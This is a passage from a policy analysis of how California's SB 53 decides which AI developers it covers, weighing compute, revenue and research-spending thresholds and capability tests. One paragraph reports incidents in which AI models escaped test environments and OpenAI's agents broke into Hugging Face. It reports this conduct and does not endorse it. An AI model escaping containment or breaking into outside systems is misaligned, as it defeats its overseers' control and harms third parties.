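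Measuring effective compute would in theory account for better methods automatically, but published estimates of the efficiency gain differ so widely that a company could easily find a respectable one that put its model on the favourable side of a threshold.

Any compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports critics' concern that companies will aim for just under 10^26 FLOP, or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds strengthen an existing incentive to use less compute. The added incentive is probably small for the largest companies, which already save tens of millions of dollars by making a run more efficient. It also probably doesn't explain Anthropic's smaller runs, since the company is asking for a lower threshold.

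### Testing models or regulating companies

Capability tests would address the problem most directly. A test could have identified GPT-5 as stronger than GPT-4.5 regardless of how much training compute each had used. But testing requires a finished or nearly finished model, so regulators can't use it to decide which training runs to watch. The result also depends on inference-time compute, so a law would have to specify how long a model may reason and which tools it may use. Regulators would need new tests as old ones became outdated, and someone would have to pay for them.

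Laws could also apply to companies regardless of the size of any single model. Revenue is easy to check, and California already uses it. The drafters of SB 53 added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening small start-ups and later raised it to $500 million. But revenue alone is a poor guide to danger, because a state-funded developer such as the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon, could build a powerful model while earning very little.

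Research spending is closer to what matters than the compute used in final training runs, which account for only a small part of that spending. A spending threshold would cover Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars a year on research compute, regardless of how little compute each Claude model took. A threshold of $500 million a year in spending on research and training compute would also have covered OpenAI in 2024. It would have missed MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent less than half that amount in the years their filings cover, and it would almost certainly have missed DeepSeek. Companies could dispute which expenses count as research, and a law based on spending could burden a large company's harmless small models.

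A proposed California ballot measure would take the company-level approach further. It would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet certain thresholds of scale (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell before training that it will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests, even though tests would probably identify dangerous models more accurately.

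A separate review for Newsom, which goes beyond the definitions, followed several incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had found the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it.

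The review's recommendations, published in November 2026, include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would then be subject to the state's basic safety standards. But small companies would also have to meet those standards, which SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds were meant to prevent. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).
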